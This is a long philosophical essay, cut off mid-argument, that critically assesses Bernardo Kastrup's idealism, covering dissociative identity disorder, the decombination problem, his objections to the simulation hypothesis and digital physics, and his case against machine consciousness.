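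The researchers measured blood flow in the brain. They discarded some scans, mostly because of movement or poor signal, which left 11 patients and 12 actors. When the patients were in the fearful identity, they had more blood flow in areas involved in bodily sensation, movement and thinking about oneself. When the actors played that identity, they had more blood flow in areas associated with empathy. The team concluded that role-playing doesn't explain the disorder. *Fact or Factitious?* (2012), an earlier study by Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues, compared 11 patients with 18 healthy women imitating the disorder. The imitators could not reproduce the patients' brain activity or bodily reactions on hearing an account of a traumatic memory.

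The 2014 results are suggestive, but the sample was small, and 13 of the 15 patients were on medication. Schlumpf and colleagues relied on participants to report which identity had been present. They also used a lenient statistical threshold that did not correct for the number of places in the brain they examined, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The actors had a demanding task while the patients were only asked to rest, and this could have produced different scans. To address this, the team later scanned 15 healthy women at rest, whose scans also differed from the patients'.

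Kastrup infers that dissociation has a recognisable extrinsic appearance. He thinks living bodies are what dissociation in the universal consciousness looks like, just as these patterns of brain activity are what dissociation in a patient looks like. The scans make it less likely that the patients were acting. But materialists also expect different mental states to go with different brain activity, whether a patient is two subjects or one subject in two very different moods. Because the team scanned one identity at a time, the results also can't show whether two were ever conscious together.

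### A disputed diagnosis

Psychiatrists disagree about what causes the disorder. Some think that people split off unbearable childhood experiences into separate identities. Others think that therapists and the media lead suggestible people with an existing mental illness to interpret their symptoms as separate identities. In *Alters of the Cosmos*, on the blog Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins notes that a popular film about multiple personalities always seems to bring a boom in diagnoses. He adds that only the most hardened sceptics ever thought the patients were lying.

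Roepke, Priebe and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder*, reviewed more than 270 studies and concluded that the diagnosis is "insufficiently validated". The symptoms overlap heavily with those of complex post-traumatic stress disorder and borderline personality disorder, and many of the studies reuse the same groups of 11 or 32 patients. Estimates of its prevalence also vary widely. One analysis put it at 1.3% of the general population, which would mean more than a million people in Germany, yet in 2023 German psychiatric and psychosomatic departments recorded it as the main diagnosis in only 381 cases.

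The conclusion Roepke and colleagues reach about memory matters most for Kastrup. Most experiments have failed to confirm patients' frequent reports that one identity doesn't know what another has experienced. The links that patients believe are missing from the graph often seem to be there. The researchers advise therapists to correct the belief that memories don't pass between identities.

Kastrup could reply that he needs only a few genuine cases. That is true, but they would still have to be found. He could also say that information crosses the boundary between identities without any association, as he thinks it does in perception. But then a memory passing from one identity to another would never be evidence that the two are connected, and it is hard to see what other evidence there could be.

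Neither explanation of the disorder obviously applies to a universal mind, which has no parents or therapist who could have caused it to divide. In *Looking back, looking forward, and the "tyrant in me"*, a 2018 blog page that includes his reply to Hankins, Kastrup accepts that the first alter may have been very unlikely to form. He says organisms then evolved ways to produce more alters through reproduction, which is also how he answers Hankins's question about how sex between two alters could create a third. At most, then, he can use psychiatry as evidence that a mind can divide, but he does not explain why the universal mind did.

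### Why living things?

Anyone who thinks the universal mind has divided must say which things in the world are the resulting subjects. Rosenberg calls this the boundary problem. Kastrup answers that they are living organisms, partly because feeling and direct control stop at the surface of the body. He adds that each of us has a single, integrated field of experience, so we have no direct reason to suppose that it is made up of smaller subjects.

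Kastrup uses metabolism to extend this from people to bacteria and trees. He argues that life is a natural category because all organisms share an intricate set of processes, including protein folding and the copying of DNA into RNA. He also claims that the boundary of a person's mind seems to become "porous" when metabolism slows or stops, which would suggest that metabolism sustains the dissociation. This criterion excludes today's computers, which don't metabolise.

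Life may well be a natural category, but it doesn't follow that all and only living things have minds. Stars also share a process, nuclear fusion, that sets them apart from other objects. Another difficulty is that metabolism can stop and restart. Fertility clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen, where chemical activity practically ceases, and some grow into children years later. Kastrup would have to say either that freezing ends an alter and thawing creates one, or that an alter can exist without the metabolism that is supposed to be its outward appearance.

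### Why don't a patient's alters have bodies of their own?

Hankins asks why dissociation in a patient doesn't produce a new body for each identity if dissociation in the universal consciousness produces living bodies. He suspects Kastrup's best option is to treat the two kinds of dissociation as analogous rather than identical.

Kastrup agrees that a disorder of the human mind can't literally afflict the whole of nature. He claims only that something like it occurs there. Separate bodies would correspond to separate dissociative processes in the patient's brain. He regards the disorder as a "proof-of-principle" that nature contains processes powerful enough to make one consciousness seem like many.

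This answers the question about bodies, since an alter within a person needn't look like an alter within the universe. But it weakens the analogy. Kastrup holds that our sense organs are the outward appearance of the boundary around each of us, and a patient's identities all share one set of sense organs, so a different sort of boundary must separate them. The identities also arise in a living brain, which a materialist would use to explain the division. These cases are therefore not good evidence that a mind could divide before there were any brains.

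### One subject or many?

Chalmers considers an argument that even if we knew everything the universal mind experiences, we could still conceive of it having those experiences without any other subjects, such as you, existing. If what we can conceive of in this way is possible, the universal mind's experiences don't guarantee that you exist. Kastrup can't easily dismiss this argument, because he faults materialists on the grounds that nobody can deduce experience from physical facts. Nobody has shown how to deduce the existence of many subjects from facts about one, either.

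Kastrup could avoid the argument by denying that there are any further subjects. In *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments* (2020), he describes dissociation as "one mind believing itself to be many". He accepts that this belief is an illusion, and says he needs the illusion to explain why we take ourselves to be separate.

On this view, you are the universal mind, and so is everyone else. Chalmers raises two objections. If you and your neighbour are both identical to the universal mind, you are identical to each other, which seems obviously false. The universal mind also has countless experiences that you apparently lack, such as your neighbour's toothache. Chalmers suggests, in answer to both, that the universal mind may have all these experiences in different modes, and that in each mode it has no access to the experiences in the others. You would then be feeling your neighbour's toothache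 too, without knowing it.

Chalmers thinks this makes introspection fail on a massive scale, but he considers the view coherent and worth taking seriously. It doesn't contradict Kastrup's starting point, because you can know that you are having one experience without knowing about all the others you are having. But it fits poorly with Kastrup's 2018 paper, where he writes that different alters "are different subjects".

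If they are different subjects, Kastrup has to explain how one subject can contain others. Chalmers observes that parts of a subject are not usually subjects. Your visual experiences are part of your experience, but there doesn't seem to be a second subject in you who has only those. Miller (2018) argues in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?* that the decombination problem is equivalent to the combination problem that panpsychists face, because both concern subjects that are parts of other subjects.

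Coleman's colour example supports Miller. If Ruth sees only blue and the surgeon sees only red, a universal mind that experiences both colours together has neither Ruth's point of view nor the surgeon's. If it doesn't experience them together, it is hard to say what makes it a single mind. Kastrup answers that all alters share the same underlying consciousness and the same basic sense of being an "I". But two people's senses of being an "I" could be exactly alike without making them one person.

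The philosophers Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager have proposed borrowing a solution from the view that the universe is one fundamental whole. People who hold this view have to explain how a single basic thing can vary from place to place. Miller (2021), in *The Decombination Problem for Cosmopsychism is not the Heterogeneity Problem*, replies that explaining how one mind becomes many is a different problem and that those solutions don't carry over. For instance, a carpet can be red at one end and blue at the other without containing two points of view.

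A more promising approach is to deny that an experience can belong to only one subject. In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs (2014) argues that a composite subject could share the experiences of its parts, and that those experiences would still be private in a weaker sense. The Brains Blog's *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure* describes cases in which a whole owes its consciousness entirely to one part, so that two subjects share one stream of experience. If this is possible, the universal mind could feel Ruth's pain while the surgeon could not. But panpsychists can use the same idea to explain how small minds form large ones, so it gives Kastrup no advantage over them.

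Kastrup thinks he has such an advantage because we observe minds dividing, but nobody has ever met two people who merged into one. Yet therapists who treat dissociative identity disorder often try to integrate a patient's identities. If the identities are separate subjects, a successful integration would be the kind of merger Kastrup says we never see. If they were one subject all along, integration merges no subjects, but then the disorder is not an example of one subject becoming many.

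## Why does Kastrup reject the simulation hypothesis as an account of reality?

Kastrup's main complaint about the simulation hypothesis is that its supporters make no claim about what everything ultimately is. He does make such a claim, although he has not fully explained how one mind could become many.

He made this complaint most bluntly in the online discussion group Metaphysical Speculations. In a discussion there titled *idealism and the virtual reality hypothesis*, felipezandim (2015) had asked whether reality might be a computation that a universal mind carries out. Kastrup joined the discussion with three posts on 5 March 2017.

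In the first post, Kastrup called idealism "totally distinct" from the ideas of "Bostrom and other bozos", whose views "simply postpone the question of ontology and make it inaccessible". Ontology is the study of what exists and what it ultimately is. Kastrup added that idealism is just as distinct from digital physics. When Jason Barr, another member of the group, objected that idealism and digital physics don't exclude each other, Kastrup replied that he had said only that they are different claims. He thought people could always interpret them as agreeing, but he considered this a "language game".

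Barr then argued that digital physics leads to idealism. He said the universe must run either on an ordinary computer or in a mind, and that an ordinary computer would have to be bigger than the universe. In his one-sentence third post, Kastrup agreed that some tenets of digital physics "only make sense if couched in idealism".

Barr's argument is a poor reason for agreeing, because an ordinary computer and a mind are not the only options. Quantum physics is hard to simulate on ordinary computers. A full description of *n* qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, can take 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 qubits can take about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But as Bostrom points out, simulators could use quantum computers, and the physics of their world might allow much more powerful machines than ours does. Kastrup instead argues that digital physics needs idealism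 because information can't exist on its own.

He returned to the subject in August 2018 in *Universal Mind & Quantum Mechanics*, a Voices of VR podcast interview that touched on the virtual worlds people enter with a headset. Kastrup said that every experience is real as an experience, so in that sense a virtual world is as real as the street outside. But a person programmed the virtual world, whereas the street belongs to the "natural unfolding of mind at large". Chalmers also counts virtual objects as real, but because of their structure and effects, so his reason applies even to a virtual table that nobody is looking at, while Kastrup's covers only what someone experiences.

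Kastrup objects that even if a computer ran our world, we would not have learned what reality is. He does not argue in the posts or the interview that no computer runs it.

### Does the simulation hypothesis only postpone the question?

Kastrup gives the postponement argument in one sentence. Spelled out, it might run like this:

1. An account of reality has to include a claim about what everything ultimately is.
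2. If we live in a simulation, a computer in another world produces ours.
3. The simulation hypothesis includes no claim about what that other world ultimately is.
4. So anyone who accepts the hypothesis still faces the original question, but about a different world.
5. We can't observe that world, so the question has become harder to answer.

Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, makes a similar point. If we discovered that a computer runs our world, he says, we would learn an ordinary fact about where our world comes from. The world containing the computer might be physical, purely mathematical or mental.

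The third step is true of the bare simulation hypothesis, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, because he offers no theory of what is fundamental. His position is like that of scientists who have suggested that life reached Earth from Mars inside a meteorite. Their suggestion doesn't explain how life began, and if it is right, the evidence is harder to reach than we thought, but neither point shows that life began on Earth.

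The argument works against people who treat the simulation hypothesis as an alternative to both materialism and idealism. It doesn't work against the materialist reading of the hypothesis, which already answers the question by claiming that base reality is physical. Against that reading, Kastrup has to fall back on his general case against materialism.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Chalmers*, Chalmers says he thinks the hypothesis answers at least part of Immanuel Kant's question of what things are in themselves, apart from how they appear to us. A glass of water looks clear and has a certain shape. If we are in a simulation, Chalmers says, the glass in itself is a set of data structures on a computer. Kastrup can accept this and still ask what the computer is in itself.

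Bostrom mentions the possibility of simulations within simulations "all the way down", with no base reality. The question of what reality is would then pass from one level to the next without end. Kastrup would presumably find this absurd, because every level would depend on another for its reality and none would have its own. That objection supports the existence of a base reality, but it doesn't show that base reality is mental.

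*Fictions and simulations*, the 2022 essay on the Essentia Foundation's website, takes this further step. In a racing game, the cars exist only because the hardware does, and the hardware belongs to the same world as the engineers who built it. The essay generalises from this example, arguing that whatever hosts a simulation belongs to the fundamental reality underneath. It concludes that consciousness must belong to the fundamental reality too, because the world we perceive exists in our consciousness.

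The generalisation is false if simulations can contain other simulations. A character in one video game could play another, and the host of the second game would not be fundamental. The essay mentions such nested worlds, then considers whether consciousness might also be a simulation. It argues that a simulated world can contain only things that we define by their relations to other things, whereas the taste of a mango is what it is independently of anything else. The argument therefore depends on a claim about experience that materialists reject, and the three levels of reality add little to it.

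The fifth step, that simulation puts the answer out of reach, is partly right. Drob observes that if we are in a simulation, the laws our physicists discover might hold only here. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that what he teaches at MIT would then be "the simulated laws of physics". Drob concludes that the simulation hypothesis undermines the materialism that led people to it, and he cites the philosopher Diller, who says the simulation argument made her take idealism more seriously. But losing our evidence about base reality does not give us evidence that it is mental, and Drob himself says that people in a simulation could not settle the matter.

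If we lived in a simulation, Kastrup would also lose some of his own evidence. He argues from experiments on entangled particles that the world behind our perceptions is mental, but in a simulation those experiments would reveal only how somebody had programmed the particles. His main argument would be less affected, because it starts from the fact that experience exists, which a conscious person in a simulation would know as surely as anyone else. By Kastrup's own method, people in a simulation could therefore still investigate whether reality is mental.

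Bostrom says that the simulators could also "uplift" us out of the simulation into their level of reality. We could then examine the computer that had been running our world, but we would still disagree about whether it was fundamentally material or mental.

### Can information exist on its own?

Digital physics has no outside computer, so it can't be criticized for merely moving the question to another world. Kastrup objects instead that the theory makes no sense. His first forum post included a passage from a forthcoming paper. In the finished version, published in his 2018 paper on mind and matter, he mainly criticizes three people. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin holds that the universe is fundamentally a computational process. Tegmark describes the universe as a "set of abstract entities with relations between them" and dismisses atoms and stars as unnecessary "baggage". The philosopher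 Luciano Floridi takes information to be fundamental.

The argument relies on the measure of information that Claude Shannon introduced when he founded information theory in 1948. Shannon measured information by the possible states of a system. If a system has *N* equally likely states, finding out which one it is in gives you log₂ *N* bits. Learning the suit of a randomly drawn card, for example, gives you two bits, because there are four suits. Kastrup infers that information is a property of something else, such as a pack of cards. Saying that information exists by itself is like saying, as Lewis Carroll did, that the Cheshire Cat's grin remained after the cat had gone. Kastrup doubts that we can form a clear idea of what it would mean for information to exist this way.

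This is a good argument against the view that reality consists of information in Shannon's sense. You can't tell from "two bits" whether you are dealing with cards or the wind, so an amount of information can't be all there is to a thing. But the people Kastrup criticises mostly have something else in mind. Fredkin is interested in particular bits and the rules by which they change, not in how many there are. Tegmark's abstract entities are not amounts of information either, and Kastrup misdescribes him as believing the universe consists "purely of numbers".

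Kastrup also accuses Tegmark of denying that there is anything for his mathematics to describe. Tegmark distinguishes the equations that physicists write down from the structure those equations describe, and he identifies the universe with the structure. He would therefore answer that he isn't replacing the universe with a description.

Floridi is an odd target for a critic of digital physics because, according to Drob, he thinks that "digital" applies to our models of the world and not to the world itself, which consists of structures and relations. Kastrup cites a passage where Floridi calls information "an elusive concept" with several meanings, and objects that nobody could refute a theory based on something so vague. But "mind" has several meanings too. Kastrup specifies which one he intends, and someone who believes information is fundamental can do the same.

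Kastrup's argument also does not count against the simulation hypothesis itself. Bostrom's simulators have computers, so the information that makes up our world would be a property of their hardware, as Kastrup requires.

### What would the information belong to?

Kastrup accepts that information could belong to something material. In the 2018 paper he says that the system it belongs to is a physical arrangement, such as a computer, for a materialist, and mind for an idealist. This makes his concession to Barr puzzling. If information must belong to something, and that could be either matter or mind, then digital physics would make as much sense under materialism as under idealism. Kastrup has to rule out matter on other grounds to conclude that digital physics makes sense only under idealism.

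In his Scientific American article *Physics Is Pointing Inexorably to Mind*, Kastrup argues that physicists have looked for solidity in the wrong place, because it is a quality of experience. The ancient Greek atomists imagined atoms as solid objects with definite shapes. Physicists later found that atoms have parts, that those parts have smaller parts, and that at the lowest level there are only fields and energy, which are not solid and do not have shapes. Some physicists conclude that only the mathematics is real. In his view, physicists describe the world we perceive, and if they imagine a non-mental world behind it, they will find nothing concrete there.

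In the 2018 paper, Kastrup says that anything non-mental is abstract "by definition", because he uses "concrete" for things that have felt qualities. A materialist need not accept that definition. Philosophers more often call something concrete if it exists in space and time or can affect other things. A boulder on the sea floor is concrete in this sense even if nobody ever feels how hard it is. Kastrup can use the word differently, but then he can't treat the absence of felt qualities in physics as evidence that physics leaves out the concrete world.

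Kastrup again argues that Tegmark's view implies idealism, because a mathematical universe must be mental when numbers, sets and equations exist only in minds. The same idea underlies his third forum post, but many philosophers of mathematics disagree with it. Platonists hold that 17 would be prime even if there had never been any minds. Kent Bye, who interviewed Kastrup for Voices of VR, had recently questioned 37 mathematicians and found that many lean towards Platonism because their work feels like discovery.

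Kastrup replied to Bye that mathematicians do discover the patterns by which universal consciousness works. In his view, we find the basic laws of logic and mathematics self-evident because we are part of that consciousness, and these laws apply to distant galaxies because the galaxies are part of it too. Tegmark instead argues that mathematics fits the universe because the universe *is* a mathematical structure.

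Kastrup's explanation is less convincing because what seems self-evident isn't always true of the world. Mathematicians accepted Euclid's geometry as obvious for two thousand years, but Einstein later found that space doesn't quite fit it. Kastrup limits his claim to a core of axioms that everybody accepts. He leaves out the rule that every statement is either true or false, which he would like to reject and thinks we learn at school. This makes his claim easier to defend, but it also means the claim explains less of mathematics.

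### The reply that structure needs no bearer

Some philosophers, called ontic structural realists, deny that relations need anything underlying them. They say there may be nothing more to an electron than how it interacts with other things. The number 3 is a less controversial example. It comes after 2 and before 4, it is half of 6, and nobody thinks we also need to find out what it is made of. If numbers can be nothing but positions in a structure, perhaps electrons can too.

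*Fictions and simulations* describes this view and answers it with a comparison to a dictionary. Every word in a dictionary is defined by other words, so someone who knew none of them could never learn what any of them meant. Some words, such as "red", have to get their meaning from experience. The author takes this to show that a world of pure relations would likewise have nothing to ground it.

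The dictionary comparison shows how we come to understand things, but structural realists make a claim about what exists. A dictionary in an unknown language is useless to us, but its words are still related to one another in all those ways. Kastrup's remark about the Cheshire Cat has the same limitation, because our failure to imagine a world of pure structure might only reflect how we think.

Kastrup could strengthen his case with Newman's point that even a heap of sand contains relations of any pattern we like. Structural realists therefore have to explain what distinguishes the real structure of our world from the countless others a mathematician could define. Most would appeal to causes or laws, as Chalmers does. Tegmark instead says that every mathematical structure exists.

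Kastrup raises similar questions about Carlo Rovelli's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a physical system has properties only in relation to another system. He likes this interpretation but thinks it is incomplete. If an electron has a position only relative to an observer, and the observer is also a physical system, then the observer's properties are relative to something else, and so on without end. Rovelli also says that a description of a system consists of the information another system has about it, and Kastrup asks what this information belongs to. He thinks only a mind could end the series of relations.

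Rovelli compares such worries to the ones people had when Galileo said that speed is relative. A train moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform and at a different speed relative to the Sun, and we don't need anything absolutely at rest to make sense of this. The comparison shows that an endless series of relations can be harmless, but not that there could be relations and nothing else, since the train, the platform and the Sun all have properties besides speed.

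It is therefore an open question whether structure needs a bearer, something it belongs to. Either way, if the taste of a mango is more than a pattern of relations, as both Kastrup and Chalmers believe, then at least one thing is not pure structure. The hard problem then rules out a world of pure information, so digital physics can't be the whole truth.

### Four differences between the two universes

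Kastrup's theory and the materialist reading of simulation also imply different answers to questions that people usually associate with religion. The table compares both with the unsimulated universe that most materialists believe in.

| | Materialist simulation | Kastrup's universe | Unsimulated material universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did anyone design the world?** | Yes, though perhaps only in outline | Probably not | No |
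| **Does it serve a purpose?** | Yes, the simulators' purpose | Nobody planned one, but Kastrup thinks the world has a meaning | No |
| **Could someone switch it off?** | Yes | No | No |
| **What is death?** | Whatever the simulators have arranged | The end of a separate centre of experience, but not of consciousness | The end of a person's consciousness |

Kastrup's universe is more like an ordinary material universe than a simulation when we ask whether it was designed or could be switched off. Both answers depend on whether a computer runs our world. His idealism makes a difference mainly to the question of death.

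### Who made the world?

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, draws loose analogies between simulators and gods. The simulators made the world we see, are more intelligent than we are, and can break our laws of nature and monitor everything that happens here. But they may be entirely physical beings, and unless they live in base reality, they are simulated too. Drob quotes Chalmers's joke that our creator may be "just some teenage hacker in the next universe up". According to *If We're Living in a Simulation, The Gods Might Be Crazy* (Blog of the APA, 2024), Chalmers puts the chance that we are in a simulation at 25% or more. Anyone who agrees should think it at least that likely that our world has a maker, even if they don't believe in anything supernatural.

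The simulators may not have designed very much. Some computer games generate the landscape as the player reaches it, and Bostrom suggests that simulators could use a far more advanced version of this technique. A meteorologist who runs a climate model chooses the equations and starting conditions but doesn't design each storm. Our simulators might likewise have chosen our physics without planning for any of us.

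Kastrup thinks universal consciousness produced the world without planning it, because it probably lacks metaconsciousness. According to Richard Grego's July 2025 essay for the Essentia Foundation, Kastrup reasons that self-aware minds appeared only after billions of years of cosmic and biological evolution, so self-awareness can't have been there from the start.

Grego, who supports analytic idealism, thinks the claim that self-awareness evolved contradicts it, because physical evolution can't have produced anything if the physical world is only an appearance. In a note, the essay's editor gives Kastrup's answer: evolution is what certain mental processes look like to us, and those processes produced self-awareness. This removes the contradiction. Evidence of evolution can still show when self-awareness arose, just as a doctor can use a temperature chart to tell when an illness began even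 though the chart didn't cause it.

Another weakness in Kastrup's inference is that the time *alters* took to evolve self-awareness tells us little about the mind they separated from. Children take years to learn to read, but it doesn't follow that their parents can't read. Kastrup could reply that we shouldn't attribute an ability to universal consciousness without evidence, but that justifies doubt rather than a firm denial. Grego notes that Kastrup doesn't claim his theory rules out a self-aware universal mind.

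Grego sees evidence in the reports of people who meditate, take psychedelics or come close to death, who often describe meeting a compassionate and purposeful consciousness. If perception is like an aeroplane's dashboard, Grego says, these people have opened the cargo door and looked outside, and Kastrup should pay more attention to them than to the dials. But everyone who reports such an experience is a self-aware human being. Even if the boundary around Ruth's mind thinned for an hour, she would find it hard to tell whether the self-awareness she noticed belonged to the universe or to her.

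If Grego is right, an idealist universe could have a designer, so Kastrup's belief that nobody planned the world comes from his view of metaconsciousness rather than from idealism itself.

### What is the world for?

Simulators would presumably have a reason for running our world, such as studying history or entertaining themselves. That would give the world a purpose without giving us one, just as an experiment on rats serves a purpose that isn't the rats' own. Drob argues that we would have no more reason to worship a simulator than to worship a powerful king, since someone could create a world and still be cruel.

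Bostrom suggests that simulators might reward or punish the people they simulate, perhaps on moral grounds. Since no civilisation could be sure it was not in a simulation, all of them, even the one in base reality, would have some reason to behave well. Drob replies that this assumes the simulators share our morals. He thinks they ought to, because a programmer could change the speed of light but could not make it right to torture children. But he knows that people don't always do what they ought to, and simulators might not either.

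Kastrup told Voices of VR that the world has a meaning, though he doesn't believe it has a planned purpose. When you wake from a vivid dream, you may wonder what it meant, because it came from a mind and might point to something beyond its images. Kastrup says that if the world is also the product of mental activity, we can ask what it means too, and that finding the answer is the meaning of life. In his view, a world that wasn't mental would point to nothing beyond itself.

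The contrast is too sharp, because tree rings point to past droughts and a rash can point to measles whether or not the world is mental. Idealism adds that the thing behind our perceptions is itself an experience. Even so, if universal consciousness doesn't reflect or plan, the world would be less like a message to us than like a blush, which reveals a feeling the person didn't mean to show.

By Kastrup's own test, a simulated world would also have a meaning, because somebody's mind produced it. In the interview, he considered this only for virtual worlds that people make for each other. He thought few people would care to explore one just to learn what its programmer had been thinking, which he called "trivial and pedestrian". They would learn more about themselves, by choosing worlds that appeal to hidden parts of their own minds. We didn't choose this world, so it wouldn't have that second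 kind of meaning if it were a simulation. But the thoughts of someone who had programmed an entire universe might be well worth knowing.

### Could someone switch it off?

Simulators might shut our world down to save computing power. If every civilisation, simulated or not, ran a thousand simulations, there would be a thousand simulated worlds at the first level, a million at the second and a billion at the third, and the computer in base reality would have to run them all. Bostrom remarks that if advanced civilisations take too much computing power to simulate, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become one. He later added in the FAQ that stopping a civilisation need not end the lives of the people in it.

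In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, as summarised in *The Simulation Argument*, Preston Greene argues that we should not run ancestor simulations or do experiments to find out whether we are in one, since either might lead the simulators to end ours. This advice depends on guesses about what the simulators want. They might be running our world to see whether we would work out that it is a simulation.

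In Kastrup's idealism, nobody could switch the universe off, because nothing exists outside universal consciousness. The physical world could still end. Strictly speaking, there was no matter before the first alter, and there would be none after the last one died, though the mental activity behind it would continue. According to the editor's notes to Grego's essay, even single-celled organisms perceive a physical world, so a single bacterium would be enough to keep it going. The fact that nobody could switch universal consciousness off doesn't prove that it will last for ever, since the same is true of an unsimulated material universe, which might still end.

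### What happens when we die?

If Ruth is a program in a material simulation, her death might be as final as materialists usually think death is. But the simulators could also save a copy of her and restart it elsewhere. The philosopher Eric Steinhart, whom Drob discusses, suggests that they might "promote" us to a higher-level world. Drob accepts that an afterlife is more likely if we are in a simulation, but thinks it would matter less. It would last only as long as the computer worked and the simulators wanted to run it, and anything they revealed about ultimate reality might be just more programming.

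The restored Ruth also might not be the same person. If the simulators started two copies, each would remember the surgeon and the oak tree and believe she was Ruth. They would then lead separate lives, so they could not both be her unless one person can be in two places at once.

Kastrup holds that Ruth's living body is what her dissociation looks like from outside, so the dissociation ends when her metabolism stops for good. In his network model, the missing links would be restored, and her memories could again evoke other contents of universal consciousness. This process does not depend on anyone's decision or on a machine that might break down.

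It is less clear that Ruth would survive. Kastrup relies on Coleman's argument that when two points of view merge, neither survives, so he would have to say that Ruth's point of view ceases to exist when it rejoins the rest of universal consciousness. Her memories might last, but they would no longer belong to someone who sees the world only as she did. If universal consciousness has no metaconsciousness of its own, it might be unable to reflect that it had once been Ruth. A simulated Ruth would have a better chance of continuing as herself, provided the simulators saved her.

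## Could a simulated person be conscious?

Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that simulated people would have experiences like ours. If programs can't feel anything, then we are not programs, however many simulations there are. Even doubt about the assumption lowers the chance, under Bostrom's reasoning, that we are simulated. Kastrup's view of consciousness is therefore a stronger objection to the argument than his complaint that simulation postpones the question of what reality is.

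### The kidney argument

In *The lunacy of 'machine consciousness'*, Kastrup imagines simulating a kidney on his iMac, accurately down to the molecules. Nobody would expect the iMac to urinate on his desk. He finds it peculiar that people who see this at once still expect a simulation of a brain's information flow to be conscious.

Kastrup's point that a simulated kidney doesn't wet the real desk doesn't settle much. On Chalmers's account of virtual objects, a simulated kidney supplied with simulated blood would make virtual urine, which could wet a virtual desk. Similarly, a simulated person's toothache is supposed to hurt the simulated person, not the programmer. But Kastrup could reply that virtual urine isn't urine, just as virtual mass isn't mass. If consciousness is like urine and mass in this respect, a simulated person has only virtual pain, which has the causes and effects of pain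 but doesn't hurt.

Functionalists hold that a system with the right pattern of causes and effects has a mind, whatever it is made of. They therefore deny that consciousness is like filtering blood, which a simulated kidney can't do. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator multiplying 12 by 12, it gets 144, and you can use that answer as you would any other. The simulated calculation is a real one because calculating consists in going through the right steps, whereas filtering blood also requires actual blood. The kidney example can't show that a simulated person feels nothing unless we already know that consciousness is more like filtering blood than like calculating.

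Chalmers makes the distinction precise in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). A physical system carries out a computation if its parts cause one another to change in a way that matches the computation's rules. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile and a push locks it again. A silicon chip could have the same organisation if one signal reliably switched it one way and a second signal switched it back. Every stomach also carries out some computation, but a computer running the same computation would digest nothing, so the computation isn't what makes a process digestion. Chalmers claims that the computation is what makes something a mind.

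Searle thought this kind of theory made computation too easy to find. He said his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. Chalmers replies that the rules have to hold for every state the system could be in, not just the states it actually passes through. A computation with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and a wall is unlikely, by chance, to be structured so that the correct next state reliably follows from each of them.

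The comparison with calculation works better for materialist functionalists than for functionalists like Chalmers. A materialist can say that pain is a pattern of processing, so a simulation that reproduces the pattern reproduces the pain. Chalmers thinks that experience is more than a pattern and that a law of nature connects the two. He needs a reason to believe in this law, because the comparison shows only that simulating some things produces the real thing, not that this is true of experience.

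### Birds, aeroplanes and water pipes

In a January 2023 IAI debate, Kastrup discussed machine consciousness with Hoffman and Schneider. Schneider thought computers might well become conscious, while Hoffman thought this was the wrong question. Kastrup began writing *AI won't be conscious, and here is why* shortly after the debate. In it, he asks us to picture a brain and a computer side by side on a table. The brain is moist, burns ATP for fuel and passes signals by releasing chemicals. The computer is dry and moves electric charges through metal and silicon. They are alike only if we ignore these differences and compare abstract patterns of information flow, a choice Kastrup considers arbitrary.

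Chalmers's definition answers part of this objection, because it makes the pattern a fact about what a machine's parts cause, not just a way of describing them. Kastrup also overlooks obvious differences in appearance when he takes a brain, an oak and a bacterium all to be signs of private minds because they metabolise. Metabolism is a less abstract likeness than a shared pattern of information flow, since all three use ATP, but he still has to explain why it is the likeness that matters.

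During the debate, Kastrup asked why computers should share every property of brains, pointing out that birds can fly by flapping their upper limbs and people can't. Schneider answered that if the Wright brothers had believed only birds could fly, they wouldn't have tried to build an aeroplane. Kastrup accepts her logic and says he can't categorically refute machine consciousness, any more than he can refute the Flying Spaghetti Monster or a 19th-century teapot in orbit around Saturn. He claims only that we have no good reason to take any of them seriously.

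Kastrup argues that future computers will move charges through silicon as today's do, but with more parts and different instructions. He reasons that if silicon computers can be conscious, today's already are, and turning off your phone may be murder. If today's aren't, more parts and different instructions won't make future ones conscious. Water, pipes and valves could, in principle, do anything a computer does, and Kastrup estimates that the plumbing in a typical home is equivalent to five to ten transistors. He asks how adding pipes could ever make plumbing conscious.

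Functionalists can reject the dilemma because they think consciousness depends on how the parts are organised. A body contains much the same chemicals an hour after death as an hour before, and Kastrup himself thinks the crucial difference is what those chemicals are doing. As for the pipes, Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that it seems just as strange for 100 billion neurons to give rise to experience, yet they do. Kastrup would say that experience only accompanies the neurons, but that is no less surprising.

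Schneider replied to Kastrup in *'Machine consciousness' is not lunacy*, recommending that we "wait and see". Kastrup had already complained that nobody can refute such an attitude, and that it would oblige us to keep an open mind about the Flying Spaghetti Monster too. The comparison is unfair. We have no example of anything like the Monster, but we do know of one kind of information-processing system that goes with experience, and it is reasonable to ask which of its features matter for experience.

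Schneider agrees with Kastrup that intelligence doesn't prove consciousness. In IAI's *Big tech doesn’t want AI to become conscious*, she argues that AI could be far more intelligent than people without being conscious. She later told PRISM, a partnership for research into sentient machines, that a language model's claim to be conscious is not evidence that it is, because the model learned to talk from vast amounts of human writing. She thinks consciousness is more likely in hybrids that connect computers to organoids, small clusters of brain cells grown in a laboratory. In PRISM's *Prof Susan Schneider*, a podcast interview, she also explores the idea that consciousness is based on quantum coherence, a delicate physical state that computers can simulate without being in it. If that idea is right, a simulated person might feel nothing even though some machines could be conscious.

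### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's main argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which only the brain's material changes. Suppose surgeons replace one of Ruth's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every signal just as the neuron would have. They then replace the rest, one by one. Each chip does its neuron's job, so Ruth behaves normally throughout. If silicon can't support experience, hers must have disappeared by the end, either suddenly or gradually.

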